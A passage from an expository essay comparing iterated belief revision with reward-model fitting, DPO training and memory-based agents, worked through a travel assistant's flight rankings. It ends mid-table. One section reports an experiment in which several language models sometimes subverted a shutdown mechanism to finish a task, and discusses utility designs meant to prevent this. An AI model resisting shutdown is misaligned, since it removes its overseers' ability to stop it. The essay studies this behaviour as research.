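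Baccini and colleagues also characterise every initial ordering that suits natural revision on a finite set. Each possibility must rank among the best of those that fit some report true of it. If it ties with a rival there, another report true of it must rule out the rival and still leave it among the best that fit. Few orderings meet these conditions. With two yes-or-no attributes and reports about each, only the flat ordering does.

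### Mistakes that someone later corrects

The discussion so far has assumed that every report is true. Baltag and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing "fair" streams, which contain finitely many errors, each later followed by its exact negation. A fair stream must still include every true report.

Conditioning fails after one false report, which permanently deletes the truth. Lexicographic revision remains universal when every report has a denial. The proof relies on the earlier point that a later reversal makes an old correction redundant. Once the traveller has reversed all her errors, the assistant's ordering is the same as if she had never made them.

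Baccini and colleagues prove that natural revision loses its guarantee on such streams, even with finitely many possibilities and a flat start. In their example, the true possibility stays tied with a rival forever. The true possibility can also do worse than tie. Suppose the traveller's one ideal flight is bd̄, the cheap one with a stop. She truthfully says ¬d, then makes two mistakes, ¬b and d. After that she alternates between b and ¬d, both true.

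| Report | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| ¬d | {bd̄, b̄d̄} > {bd, b̄d} | {bd̄, b̄d̄} > {bd, b̄d} |
| ¬b (mistake) | b̄d̄ > bd̄ > {bd, b̄d} | b̄d̄ > b̄d > bd̄ > bd |
| d (mistake) | {bd, b̄d} > b̄d̄ > bd̄ | b̄d > bd > b̄d̄ > bd̄ |
| b | bd > b̄d > b̄d̄ > bd̄ | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ |
| ¬d | b̄d̄ > bd > b̄d > bd̄ | bd̄ > b̄d̄ > bd > b̄d |
| b | bd > b̄d̄ > b̄d > bd̄ | bd̄ > bd > b̄d̄ > b̄d |
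| ¬d | b̄d̄ > bd > b̄d > bd̄ | bd̄ > b̄d̄ > bd > b̄d |

Under natural revision, the flight she wants is now ranked last and stays there. The assistant alternates between the cheap direct flight and the expensive one with a stop, each time satisfying only her latest message. Restrained revision handles this stream correctly, but it alternates in the same way if she starts with the mistakes d and ¬b and then repeats b and ¬d.

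### "Not that one"

Many corrections only reject what the assistant proposed, and natural revision handles a run of these badly. After b and d, its ordering is bd > bd̄ > {b̄d, b̄d̄}. Suppose the traveller has come to want the expensive direct flight, b̄d, and rejects everything else. When she rejects bd, the assistant offers bd̄. When she rejects that, it goes back to bd, and it never reaches the flight she wants. Lexicographic revision sends each rejected flight to the bottom, so the assistant tries every flight before repeating one.

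These rejections are different formulas, ¬(b∧d) and then ¬(b∧¬d). Even one true message can cause endless changes if it is about the agent's own beliefs, because its truth depends on what the agent believes on hearing it. In *Learning by Questions and Answers*, which presents joint work with Baltag, Smets describes a pollster named Charles. He thinks Mary will vote Democrat, and that if she doesn't, she will stay at home. In fact she will vote Republican. A trusted source tells him, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat."

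The best possibility consistent with this is that she stays at home, so under natural revision Charles comes to believe it. The source can then truthfully repeat the sentence. Charles no longer believes that she will vote Democrat, so the best possibility that makes the sentence true is now that she will. This returns him to his original ordering, and the cycle repeats. Under lexicographic revision, the same sentence leads him to believe first that she will stay at home and then that she will vote Republican, which he continues to believe.

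Smets reports a general theorem that explains this difference. If an agent starts with finitely many possibilities and receives only true messages, its best possibilities eventually stop changing under lexicographic revision, whatever the messages are about. The ordering of the other possibilities may keep changing forever.

Another result nearly fits a person who speaks up only when something is wrong. A message is belief-correcting if it is true but the agent currently believes it is false. If the agent revises lexicographically and keeps receiving such messages as long as any remain, the stream ends after finitely many steps, and everything the agent then believes is true. The agent may still lack some truths, and to guarantee that it learns those too, the person must also send truths on which it has no opinion. According to Smets, these results hold for conditioning and lexicographic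 revision but not for other methods.

### Do human corrections meet the assumptions?

The theorems favour lexicographic revision over natural and restrained revision, but they assume a great deal about the person giving the corrections.

A fair stream contains finitely many errors, but a person who occasionally presses the wrong button will keep doing so. Suppose 5% of the traveller's messages are wrong about what she wants. Under any operator that satisfies success, the best options always satisfy the newest message, so whenever that message is wrong, they exclude what she wants. The assistant is therefore wrong after at least 5% of her messages, no matter how many it has received. An agent can improve on this only if it sometimes does not follow the latest message. Aravanis reports that Schwind and colleagues built a noise-tolerant learning method on improvement operators, and that it performs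 competitively with standard methods for sorting examples into two classes.

People also seldom take back a mistake in the form the theorem requires. When the traveller rejected the 4 a.m. departure, the assistant recorded her complaint as ¬(b∧d), which was false of her real preferences. She is unlikely to write later that she does want a cheap direct flight, because she doesn't know what the assistant recorded. Under lexicographic revision, repeating the truth can correct the error without a retraction. If she asks for b and then d again, the two requests together outrank the older complaint. Biased errors are harder to repair, since a person who doesn't notice a bias has no reason to reverse it or to say anything different next time. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) adds biases to this framework and uses computer simulations to study their effect on learning.

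Completeness is just as demanding, because the traveller comments only on the flights she sees. If the assistant never shows her y and z together, she may never say which she prefers, and the assistant will then settle on a ranking that may be wrong. The theorems also don't establish how long it takes to reach the right ranking. For a strict ranking of ten flights, even a traveller who never errs must report at least the nine comparisons between flights next to each other in the ranking before her answers rule out every other ranking.

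Lexicographic revision can still find the right ordering if her preferences change a finite number of times. After each change, one can treat the earlier reports that have become false as errors about her new preferences, and the method will find the new target if she reverses all of them. It has nothing to converge to if her preferences keep changing, or if the assistant keeps changing them.

Finally, the right answer has to be among the hypotheses. If an assistant describes flights only by b and d, it has no hypothesis in which the traveller likes the cheap direct flight at noon but dislikes the one at 4 a.m. If both flights keep coming up, her honest reactions will keep appearing to contradict each other.

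The same happens if she really has cyclic preferences and keeps reporting x≻y, y≻z and z≻x in that order. No ranking fits all three, so whichever ranking the assistant considers, at least a third of her reports are errors. Lexicographic revision always keeps the two latest reports. After the first round, it ranks z first after x≻y, x first after y≻z, and y first after z≻x, so it always recommends the flight that her latest report did not mention.

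## How does fitting a reward model differ from revising an ordering?

A revision operator changes an ordering after each correction. Developers who train a system on human feedback usually collect many comparisons first, then find the scores that best fit all of them together. The resulting reward model can rank the options in a way that no revision operator would.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. If options x and y have scores s_x and s_y, the probability that a person prefers x is

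P(x≻y) = e^(s_x) / (e^(s_x) + e^(s_y)) = σ(s_x − s_y)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

Fitting means choosing the scores that minimise the loss

L = − Σ wᵢ · log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

where the sum runs over all comparisons and wᵢ is the weight of comparison i, normally 1. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe how reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this loss. Developers collect comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, train the agent on the fitted rewards, and repeat.

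With weight 1, a comparison adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the loss when the two options have equal scores, more when the loser scores higher, and almost nothing when the winner scores much higher. So if the total loss is below log 2, the scores must agree with every comparison. Brown and colleagues prove this guarantee for a more general kind of feedback. The total loss for a cycle can never be below log 2. For x≻y, y≻z and z≻x, the minimum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

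### Three fits of one cycle

The next table shows the scores that minimise the loss for the traveller's cycle under different weights. These figures and the other worked numbers below come from solving the formulas by hand, not from a published experiment.

| Weights on x≻y, y≻z, z≻x | Fitted ranking | Gaps, from the top | Corrections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | x, y and z tie | 0 and 0 | none, but none satisfied |
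| 1, 1, 3 | z > y > x | 0.64 and 0.64 | x≻y and y≻z |
| 1, 2, 4 | y > z > x | 0.32 and 1.33 | x≻y |

Each comparison pushes its winner's reward up and its loser's down by an amount equal to its weight times the probability the model gives to the opposite answer. At the minimum of the loss, these pushes cancel for every flight, so all three comparisons in the cycle must push equally hard. With weights 1, 1 and 3, the first two comparisons have the same gap between winner and loser by symmetry. If that gap is −h, the third is 2h, because the gaps around the cycle sum to zero. Setting the pushes equal and writing u = e^h gives u³ = 2u + 3, so u ≈ 1.893 and h ≈ 0.64.

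No maximal consistent subset supports the ranking in the middle row. It satisfies only z≻x, although another ranking could satisfy z≻x and either one of the older corrections. It fits better under the Bradley–Terry model because the model assumes that people are more likely to misjudge two options whose scores are close. Two errors across small gaps are more probable than one across a large gap, so the fitted score of y is halfway between those of z and x, and both older answers count as small errors.

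In a cycle of three, the fitted model keeps a comparison exactly when its weight exceeds the harmonic mean of the other two weights, 2ab/(a+b) for weights a and b. With weights 1, 1 and 3, the model reverses y≻z because its weight of 1 is below the threshold of 1.5. With weights 1, 2 and 4, y≻z has weight 2, which exceeds the threshold of 1.6, so the fit agrees with the newest-first procedure. Steadily growing weights always meet this condition, even 10, 11 and 12. But a traveller who gives all three answers once and then repeats only z≻x produces weights of 1, 1 and 2, so the model reverses both of her other answers.

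### Order of arrival and the newest correction

The loss is a sum, so shuffling the comparisons doesn't change it. Brown and colleagues state the underlying assumption that each piece of feedback is independent of the others given the reward function. At the minimum of the loss, all six orders in which the traveller could report her cycle therefore lead to the same three-way tie. Newest-first always keeps the last two reports, so the six orders produce three different rankings. A neural network that trains on one batch after another and stops early can still depend on the order, and how much it does is an empirical question.

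Fitting also doesn't guarantee that the model will agree with the newest comparison. In the earlier example, x beat ten other flights, each of them beat z, and the traveller's newest correction was z≻x. With equal weights, the fitted reward for x is 4.42 higher than for z, and the model gives her newest correction a probability of 1.2%. This is reasonable if z≻x was a slip. If she meant it, developers could raise its weight, and z overtakes x once the weight passes 10. But the ten other flights then all rank below z and above x, which reverses all twenty older comparisons, whereas newest-first would have kept ten of them.

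Training is more like the improvement operators than like ordinary revision, because gradient descent, the standard fitting method, also moves in small steps. Suppose y leads x by 2 and the traveller says x≻y. If the developers train on that comparison alone with a step size of 0.1, x overtakes y at the fifteenth step. In normal training, however, the older comparisons also affect the scores, which settle where all their effects balance, and that may be before x overtakes y.

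### What a tie can mean

After x≻y and then y≻x, a reward model can return the two flights to equal scores, whereas lexicographic, natural and restrained revision cannot.

But equal scores can have several causes. The traveller may have contradicted herself, as in the cycle, she may never have said anything about these flights, or she may be unable to compare them. Flights without any comparisons get equal scores because developers usually add a penalty on large scores. Without that penalty, the loss has no minimum when all the comparisons are consistent, because the scores can always move further apart.

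Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study people who cannot compare two options. Annotators who must pick one of two answers cannot report that they are unable to compare them. They may pick at random and choose differently when they see the same pair again, which makes them look irrational.

Suppose the traveller can't decide between a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive direct one, so she picks each half the time. She still does so when the cheap flight is five euros cheaper. The Bradley–Terry model must then give the direct flight the same score as the cheap flight at both prices. It therefore predicts that, offered the same cheap flight at both prices, she would pay the extra five euros half the time. If she is actually given that choice, she will pick the lower price, and no scores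 will fit all three sets of answers, even though she has made no mistake.

### What one comparison teaches about other options

A revision operator uses logic to draw conclusions about other options. If the traveller prefers bd̄ (the cheap flight with a stop) to b̄d (the expensive direct one), a list of comparisons gains that comparison and whatever follows from it by transitivity, but nothing about direct flights in general.

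A reward model draws conclusions from shared features. Suppose its score adds θ_b for a flight within budget and θ_d for a direct flight, and both numbers start at zero. Fitting her one comparison raises θ_b and lowers θ_d by the same amount, which gives

bd̄ > {bd, b̄d̄} > b̄d

The model now ranks the cheap flight with a stop above the cheap direct flight. This may well be wrong, since she could like direct flights but care more about price. More comparisons would correct the error, and without this kind of extrapolation a reward model would be useless for options nobody has compared. But the extrapolation depends on the features, and no postulate of belief revision justifies it.

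The features can also prevent the model from learning consistent preferences. Suppose she wants exactly one of the two attributes, so she prefers both bd̄ and b̄d to bd and to b̄d̄. These four comparisons fit into a single ordering. But ranking bd̄ above bd requires a negative θ_d, and ranking b̄d above b̄d̄ requires a positive one. The best fit sets θ_b and θ_d to zero and leaves all four flights tied, with a loss of log 2 per comparison, the same result as the cycle produced. A developer who sees a tie and a high loss can't tell whether the person contradicted herself or the model lacks a feature for the combination.

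Larger neural networks can represent such combinations, but their generalisations need not follow logic. The Bradley–Terry loss does not require a network that scores text to satisfy extensionality, which means treating equivalent sentences alike. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models use the same parameters for many facts, which helps them generalise but can make later revision harder. Revision should withdraw only the conclusions that a correction contradicts, but a change to shared parameters may affect other conclusions too.

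### Turning priorities into numbers

Numbers can nevertheless reproduce lexicographic revision exactly. For each flight, add 2^(i−1) points for every correction i that it satisfies, counting from the oldest:

| Flight | b: 1 point | d: 2 points | ¬(b∧d): 4 points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b̄d | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| bd̄ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| b̄d̄ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| bd | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

This is the same ordering that lexicographic revision gave after the traveller's three corrections. The two match because each correction is worth one point more than all the earlier ones combined, so the score is a binary number whose leading digit records the newest correction.

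Other weights reproduce the orderings of other operators. If the corrections earn 4, 2 and 1 points from oldest to newest, the ordering is the same as under refinement. With one point for each correction, bd, bd̄ and b̄d tie at 2, which matches the improvement operator's result after the traveller's first complaint.

All these schemes meet the Darwiche–Pearl conditions on orderings. They also meet the stricter numerical versions in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022), which require revision to preserve the exact differences within each group of options, not only their order. Adding any fixed positive bonus to every satisfying option meets these conditions, but revision succeeds only if the bonus is large enough to lift the best satisfying option above every violating one.

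A Bradley–Terry fit with weights that double for each newer comparison gives the newest-first result for the traveller's cycle, but not in general. Take five comparisons of four flights, from oldest to newest: v≻y, x≻y, y≻z, z≻v and z≻x, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Newest-first keeps the last three and ranks y first. The fitted model ranks z first, 0.52 ahead of y. If y and z had equal scores, the comparison y≻z would pull y up with only half its weight, or 2. The two oldest comparisons would be badly violated, because the two newest push v and x far below z. They would therefore pull y down with nearly their full weight, 2.67 in total, so the fit places y below z even though their combined weight is 3 and that of y≻z is 4.

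The additive score has no such problem, but its numbers grow quickly. After 30 corrections, the newest is worth 2²⁹ points, about 5×10⁸ times as much as the oldest. A standard single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot store 30 yes-or-no answers exactly.

To keep the scores small, the assistant can halve every score before each new correction and then add ½ to the flights that satisfy the correction. The rescaling doesn't change the ordering, and it keeps all scores between 0 and 1, the range to which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, normalise rewards. But after 30 corrections, the oldest adds only about one billionth to a flight's score. Chi and colleagues call a policy ε-accurate if its value is within ε of the best possible. For a single choice of flight with ε = 0.01, such a policy can ignore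 all but the latest seven corrections, because the earlier ones together add less than 0.008.

Regularisation, which penalises complicated or extreme reward functions, makes this even harder. If the penalty grows with the square of each bonus, the penalty for the newest of 30 corrections is about 3×10¹⁷ times the penalty for the oldest. Brown and colleagues also penalise steep changes in reward between similar behaviours, because an agent learns more easily from smoother rewards. But lexicographic priorities require a large jump in reward wherever a recent correction separates two similar options.

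### Priorities that no number can outweigh

Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that any positive amount, added to itself often enough, exceeds any other amount. So enough small advantages always outweigh a large one. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up this property for some preferences. A non-Archimedean utility can be a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares two options by the first number in each list, looks at the second only if the first numbers are equal, and so on.

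Suppose the assistant lists the traveller's corrections from newest to oldest and, for each flight, writes 1 for every correction it satisfies and 0 for every one it doesn't. The expensive direct flight gets (1, 1, 0) and the cheap direct flight gets (0, 1, 1). Ranking flights by the first entry where their lists differ also reproduces lexicographic revision, without enormous weights.

Benavoli and colleagues instead use such lists to design an agent that shuts down when a person presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its task well. If the utility of obeying the button is added to the utility of the task, a valuable enough task can make evading shutdown the better choice. They therefore place the shutdown instruction ahead of the task in the list. The first number rewards shutting down after "shut down" and staying on after "don't shut down". They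 suggest that developers could similarly rank the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to a language model, strictly above the user's messages.

Such priorities don't seem to arise by themselves. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user prompt to the system prompt made most of them more likely to resist shutdown, although the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

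Strict priority has drawbacks too. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that preferences that depend on the instruction in this way are hard to learn from preference data. The later numbers in the list also matter only when the earlier ones are exactly equal. That happens often with yes-or-no attributes, but if the first number were the fare in cents, the assistant would choose a flight with two stops to save one cent. Similarly, under uncertainty, an agent that compares expected values would give up any amount of usefulness for the smallest increase in the probability of obeying the first instruction. This may be acceptable for a shutdown button, but it is much less attractive for a traveller's latest correction.

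### Keeping several hypotheses

Fitting returns one set of scores. Bayesian inference instead assigns a probability to every reward function, or every ranking, and updates all of them:

P(ranking | comparisons) ∝ P(ranking) × P(comparison 1 | ranking) × … × P(comparison n | ranking)

The factors can be multiplied in any order, so the order in which the comparisons arrive doesn't affect this method's result either. Evidence whose joint probability doesn't depend on its order is called exchangeable. The agent reaches the same probabilities whether it updates after every comparison or once at the end.

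Suppose all six strict rankings of x, y and z start out equally probable, and the traveller misreports any pair 20% of the time. After the cycle, the three rankings that satisfy two of her reports have a probability of 27% each, and the three that satisfy only one have 7% each. The three most probable rankings are exactly those that the maximal consistent subsets describe. Without any reports, all six rankings would stay at 17%, so the probabilities differ between contradictory reports and no reports, whereas the fitted scores were equal in both cases.

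If she then repeats z≻x, y≻z≻x and z≻x≻y rise to 38% each, while z≻y≻x has only 10%. Yet the Bradley–Terry model ranks the flights z≻y≻x after the same four reports. The results differ because the calculation here assumes a mistake is equally likely for every pair, whereas the Bradley–Terry model expects more mistakes between close options. A Bayesian who made the Bradley–Terry assumption would also lean towards putting y in the middle.

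The order of the corrections matters again if the agent thinks her preferences may change. Suppose it assumes a 50% chance before each new report that she has switched to a new ranking at random. After the three reports of the cycle, the most probable ranking is the newest-first one, y≻z≻x, at 32%, followed by z≻x≻y at 23%. The agent reaches this result without giving any correction absolute priority. Its reason for favouring recent corrections is also explicit, so developers could estimate how often people change their minds instead of building an assumption about it into a revision operator.

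The probabilities also help the agent decide when to ask. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is only boundedly rational, an agent remains under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about that person's utility. A single fitted score for each flight doesn't represent that uncertainty. However, the Bayesian approach can require a lot of computation. The agent can easily track six rankings, but with many flights, or a reward function with many parameters, it has to approximate.

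### Can belief revision describe training?

Aravanis argues that fitting and revision are more alike than the comparison so far suggests, and proves that lexicographic revision, together with a matching form of contraction, can model the training of certain neural networks.

The networks are feed-forward, with inputs of 0 or 1 and internal weights of any value. They compare their output with a threshold to give a yes or no. If one input stands for b and another for d, the network accepts some of the four flights and rejects the others. The set of flights it accepts corresponds to a belief set. Each training step may change which flights it accepts, so training produces a sequence of belief sets K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ.

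According to the theorem, a single revision operator and a single contraction operator can account for the whole sequence if one condition holds. For every step there are two formulas such that revising Kᵢ by one and contracting by the other gives Kᵢ₊₁. The revision is lexicographic, and the contraction is moderate contraction. Moderate contraction withdraws a formula by adding to the top class the best options that violate the formula. It then ranks the other violating options above the satisfying options that are not at the top.

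Suppose a network first accepts only the expensive flight with a stop, then only the cheap direct flight, then both cheap flights. The corresponding orderings are

b̄d̄ > {bd, bd̄, b̄d}

bd > b̄d̄ > {bd̄, b̄d}

{bd, bd̄} > b̄d̄ > b̄d

Revision by b∧d explains the first change. For the second, the agent withdraws the belief that the flight is not a cheap one with a stop, which raises bd̄ to the same rank as bd.

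The condition is that, as training proceeds, the set of inputs on which the network disagrees with any later stage can only shrink. The proof needs this because lexicographic revision can't make options tied again once it has ranked one above another. Under the condition, any flight the network newly accepts is one it has never accepted before. The proof keeps all never-accepted flights tied, so it can raise exactly the newly accepted ones in the ordering.

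But the condition also means that the network can change its answer on each input at most once. If it accepted a flight, rejected it, and then accepted it again, it would have agreed with the later stage, stopped agreeing, and then agreed again. The traveller's corrections require this reversal. A network that starts by accepting all four flights and follows b and then d ends up accepting only bd. To satisfy ¬(b∧d), it must then reject bd and accept at least one flight it has already rejected. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example that iterated revision handles most naturally, in which a later correction undoes the effect of an earlier one.

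Aravanis acknowledges that a network's design does not guarantee the condition, but considers it a regularity that often appears in practice. The evidence is two small examples. One network learned from eight samples to detect whether at least two of its three inputs were 1. Its accuracy over four stages was 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 100%. The other learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 30 images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, and classified 29 correctly by the end. The condition held in both, but the 30 images cover almost none of the second network's 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

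The theorem also describes training only after the fact, because its proof constructs the two formulas for each step from both Kᵢ and the result of the step, Kᵢ₊₁. Aravanis interprets the formulas as stand-ins for the training signal, since the labels drive the changes, but leaves the exact relation between the labels and the formulas to further study. To predict training, one would have to derive the formulas from the next batch of labels, apply the operators, and check whether the result matches the network's next state. A description of this kind requires little, since an earlier theorem by Aravanis shows that full meet revision and contraction, which discard nearly everything, can account for any single training step without the extra condition.

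Aravanis likewise constructed the orderings for the proof and did not measure them in the networks. A network's output before the threshold ranks its inputs, so one could test whether that ranking changes as lexicographic revision and moderate contraction require.

Applying revision to a large network raises a more basic problem, because all the operators described here start from formulas, comparisons or an ordering and can detect conflicts only in these. Almeida and Casals point out that traditional AGM operators assume symbolic belief sets, and that beliefs in network weights call for new ways to identify, extract and change them. Before the operators described here could detect a contradiction in the weights, someone would have to translate what the network has learned into statements that can contradict each other.

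## What happens when trained systems are corrected in sequence?

Developers can measure a network's preferences before and after each round of training, even if nobody can read its beliefs from its weights. They can then check how closely those preferences match the new corrections and how closely they still match the old ones.

### Training for one objective, then another

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, made such measurements for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The loss for an example is

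−log σ(β·h)

where β is a constant and h measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response. More exactly, h is the increase in log(probability of preferred response / probability of rejected response) relative to a frozen copy of the model. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β·h as the gap between two scores.

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in two stages, each with one objective. They tried both orders of the objectives on each of four datasets. They updated only LoRA adapters, small added matrices that amount to about 1% of the model's parameters.

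After each stage, they measured both objectives on comparisons held back from training. The reward margin is the average of β·h, with the original model as the frozen copy. Accuracy is the share of comparisons with a positive margin, so the original model scores 50% by definition. A comparison counts as correct if the preferred response has become more probable relative to the rejected one, even if the rejected one is still more probable overall.

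On HH-RLHF, a dataset with separate comparisons for harmlessness and helpfulness, training for harmlessness produced a harmless margin of 0.925 and lowered helpful accuracy to 38.1%. Training for helpfulness then raised helpful accuracy to 57.8% and cut the harmless margin to 0.707. In the opposite order, training for harmlessness cut the helpful margin by more, from 0.731 to 0.228.

The next table rearranges the accuracy figures to show how much an objective gains from coming last.

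| Dataset and objective | After its own stage, trained first | After both stages, trained first | After both stages, trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
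| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback: following instructions | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Training on an objective last raises its final score by at most 3.8 percentage points, and both harmlessness objectives score slightly higher when they come first. Bhandari and colleagues list a single random seed, so differences this small may be noise. Final scores depend much more on the objective than on its position in the sequence. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF ends above 95% in either position, probably because many of its comparisons pair a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer.

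The model also accepts the second objective only in part. Helpfulness in HH-RLHF reaches 66.1% when the model learns it first, but only 57.8% when the model learns harmlessness first. This looks more like an improvement operator than a revision operator that satisfies success. The analogy is loose, because success concerns the corrections an agent has received, and these figures come from comparisons the model has never seen.

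The losses are harder to reconcile with the postulates. Bhandari and colleagues found no comparison with opposite labels in the two HH-RLHF objectives, and fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped. Comparisons about different prompts cannot form a cycle, so a single ordering could satisfy almost all of both sets. The newest-first procedure would therefore have kept nearly every old comparison, yet the model lost 24% of its earlier margin in one training order and 69% in the other. Similarity between prompts probably contributes to these losses. A model that learns to refuse one dangerous question will also refuse similar ones, including some that are harmless, even though no two comparisons contradict each other.

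Bhandari and colleagues checked whether the second objective pushed the weights in the opposite direction from the first. In all eight runs, the two gradients were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. The researchers think drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the old comparisons from later training is a more likely explanation than direct opposition, but they call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the adapters.

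When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the firmest helpful preferences (the quarter of comparisons with the largest margins) lost the most, and the quarter with the smallest margins lost nothing on average. Haret and Wallner's agent instead gives up its least firmly held comparisons first. In UltraFeedback, whose two objectives reward similar answers, the firmest preferences gained the most.

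The experiments cover one model and two stages. They never require the model to reverse a comparison it has already learned, as the traveller's third correction would.

### When the rater's standard shifts

During a long series of corrections, the standards of the person giving them may also change. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who watched agents learn three video games and rated them continuously from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes a game. The raters gave nearly identical stretches of play very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to people first rewarding an agent for exploring and later expecting it to reach the goal.

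Pref-GUIDE turns the ratings into comparisons, but only within windows of ten consecutive clips, which last five seconds. Each window yields 45 comparisons. Two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. Ji and Chen then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons.

Suppose the traveller rates flight x at 0.5 and flight y at 0.3. After seeing some better flights, she becomes stricter and rates them at 0.1 and −0.1. Her first rating of y is higher than her second rating of x, so a model that predicts her ratings gets conflicting evidence about which flight she prefers. But she preferred x both times, and the comparisons within each window preserve this.

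Pref-GUIDE's windows help only when the rater changes how strictly she rates. If she comes to prefer y to x, the early windows contain x≻y and the later ones y≻x, and the fit adds them up without giving the newer ones priority. Pref-GUIDE therefore has no counterpart to the success postulate.

Ji and Chen tested the reward models by continuing to train the agents after the people had left. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE's agents outperformed agents whose reward model predicted the ratings directly, in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, Pref-GUIDE's agents did slightly worse than the others in one game. Performance also fell when Ji and Chen removed either the windows or the rule for ties. This supports comparing ratings that are close in time, but it doesn't establish that changing expectations caused the inconsistency, because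 fatigue would also affect neighbouring ratings in similar ways.

A second version trains a separate reward model for each person and lets all 50 models vote on every comparison. The result reflects how many models agree, so an even split becomes a tie, much as a couple's contradictory requests cancelled out when the assistant merged two orderings. This version did best with both groups, and in two games it beat a reward experts had designed by hand. Putting everyone's comparisons into one training set worked better in the bowling game but worse in the other two.

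### Learning a new person's preferences from examples

A model can also learn from corrections in its input, without any change to its weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on comparisons from many people. The model then receives some comparisons from a new person and predicts that person's next choice. In the simplified transformer they analyse, the prediction is

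P(x≻y) = σ( (1/N) · Σ zᵢ · φᵢᵀUφ )

where φᵢ is the difference between the features of the two options in example i, and zᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. φ is the same difference for x and y, and U is a matrix learned in training.

The formula averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. If the traveller says x≻y and later y≻x, the two terms cancel in the sum. She can therefore withdraw a preference, which lexicographic, natural and restrained revision never allow. But the formula doesn't guarantee success, the requirement that the model accept the latest correction. If she has said x≻y nine times and then says y≻x once, the model still predicts x.

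Sun and colleagues prove that for some people the predicted probabilities stay wrong however many comparisons the model is given. The error comes from the simplified network's fixed linear step. The average of the examples depends nonlinearly on a person's scores, and no fixed matrix can undo this for everyone. Sun and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no comparisons carry too little information, but the proof doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to enough varied comparisons from the same person would recover the scores, because how often someone chooses x over y indicates how much better they think x is.

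To remedy this, they include response times, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. For simulated people unlike those in the training data, this raised accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% in the simplified model and from 69.4% to 87.5% in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. But for simulated people like those in the training data, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.8% in the simplified model and from 92.5% to 90.5% in GPT-2.

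Sun and colleagues also used real choices between foods by 42 participants. With 16 examples from each new type of person, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. Response times show how strong a preference is, which an ordering does not. But they acknowledge that response times are hard to collect reliably, and the experiments test the model on new people, not on one person who changes her mind.

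### From physical corrections to written memories

Robotics research dealt with sequences of corrections before language model research did. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy and co-authors treated a push on a robot arm as evidence about what the person wanted. The robot compared the features of its planned path with those of the path after the push, and shifted its feature weights in the direction of the difference. In a follow-up, the robot updated only one feature's weight per push, because someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident.

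Both methods learn from each push separately. In 2021, Mengxi Li and co-authors argued that a robot should interpret pushes together, since a person may need several to achieve one aim and the first may make sense only in light of the others. In their user studies, people conveyed their objectives best when the robot reasoned about the whole sequence. An agent that stores only an ordering cannot reinterpret an earlier correction in this way. The same problem arose in Lin's example of the composers' nationalities.

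More recent agents accept corrections in words and can keep them as text. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate memory of short notes for each user. Before acting, it looks up relevant notes and asks a question if they leave the request ambiguous. If it then makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and a language model summarises the correction as a note. If an existing note is similar enough, the language model merges the two, and the merged note replaces the old one. Otherwise, the agent adds the new note to the memory.

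Liang and colleagues tested the agent with simulated users, 40 in household tasks and 20 in online shopping. The agent first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agent had another learning period before a second test. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed correctly.

| Version of the agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
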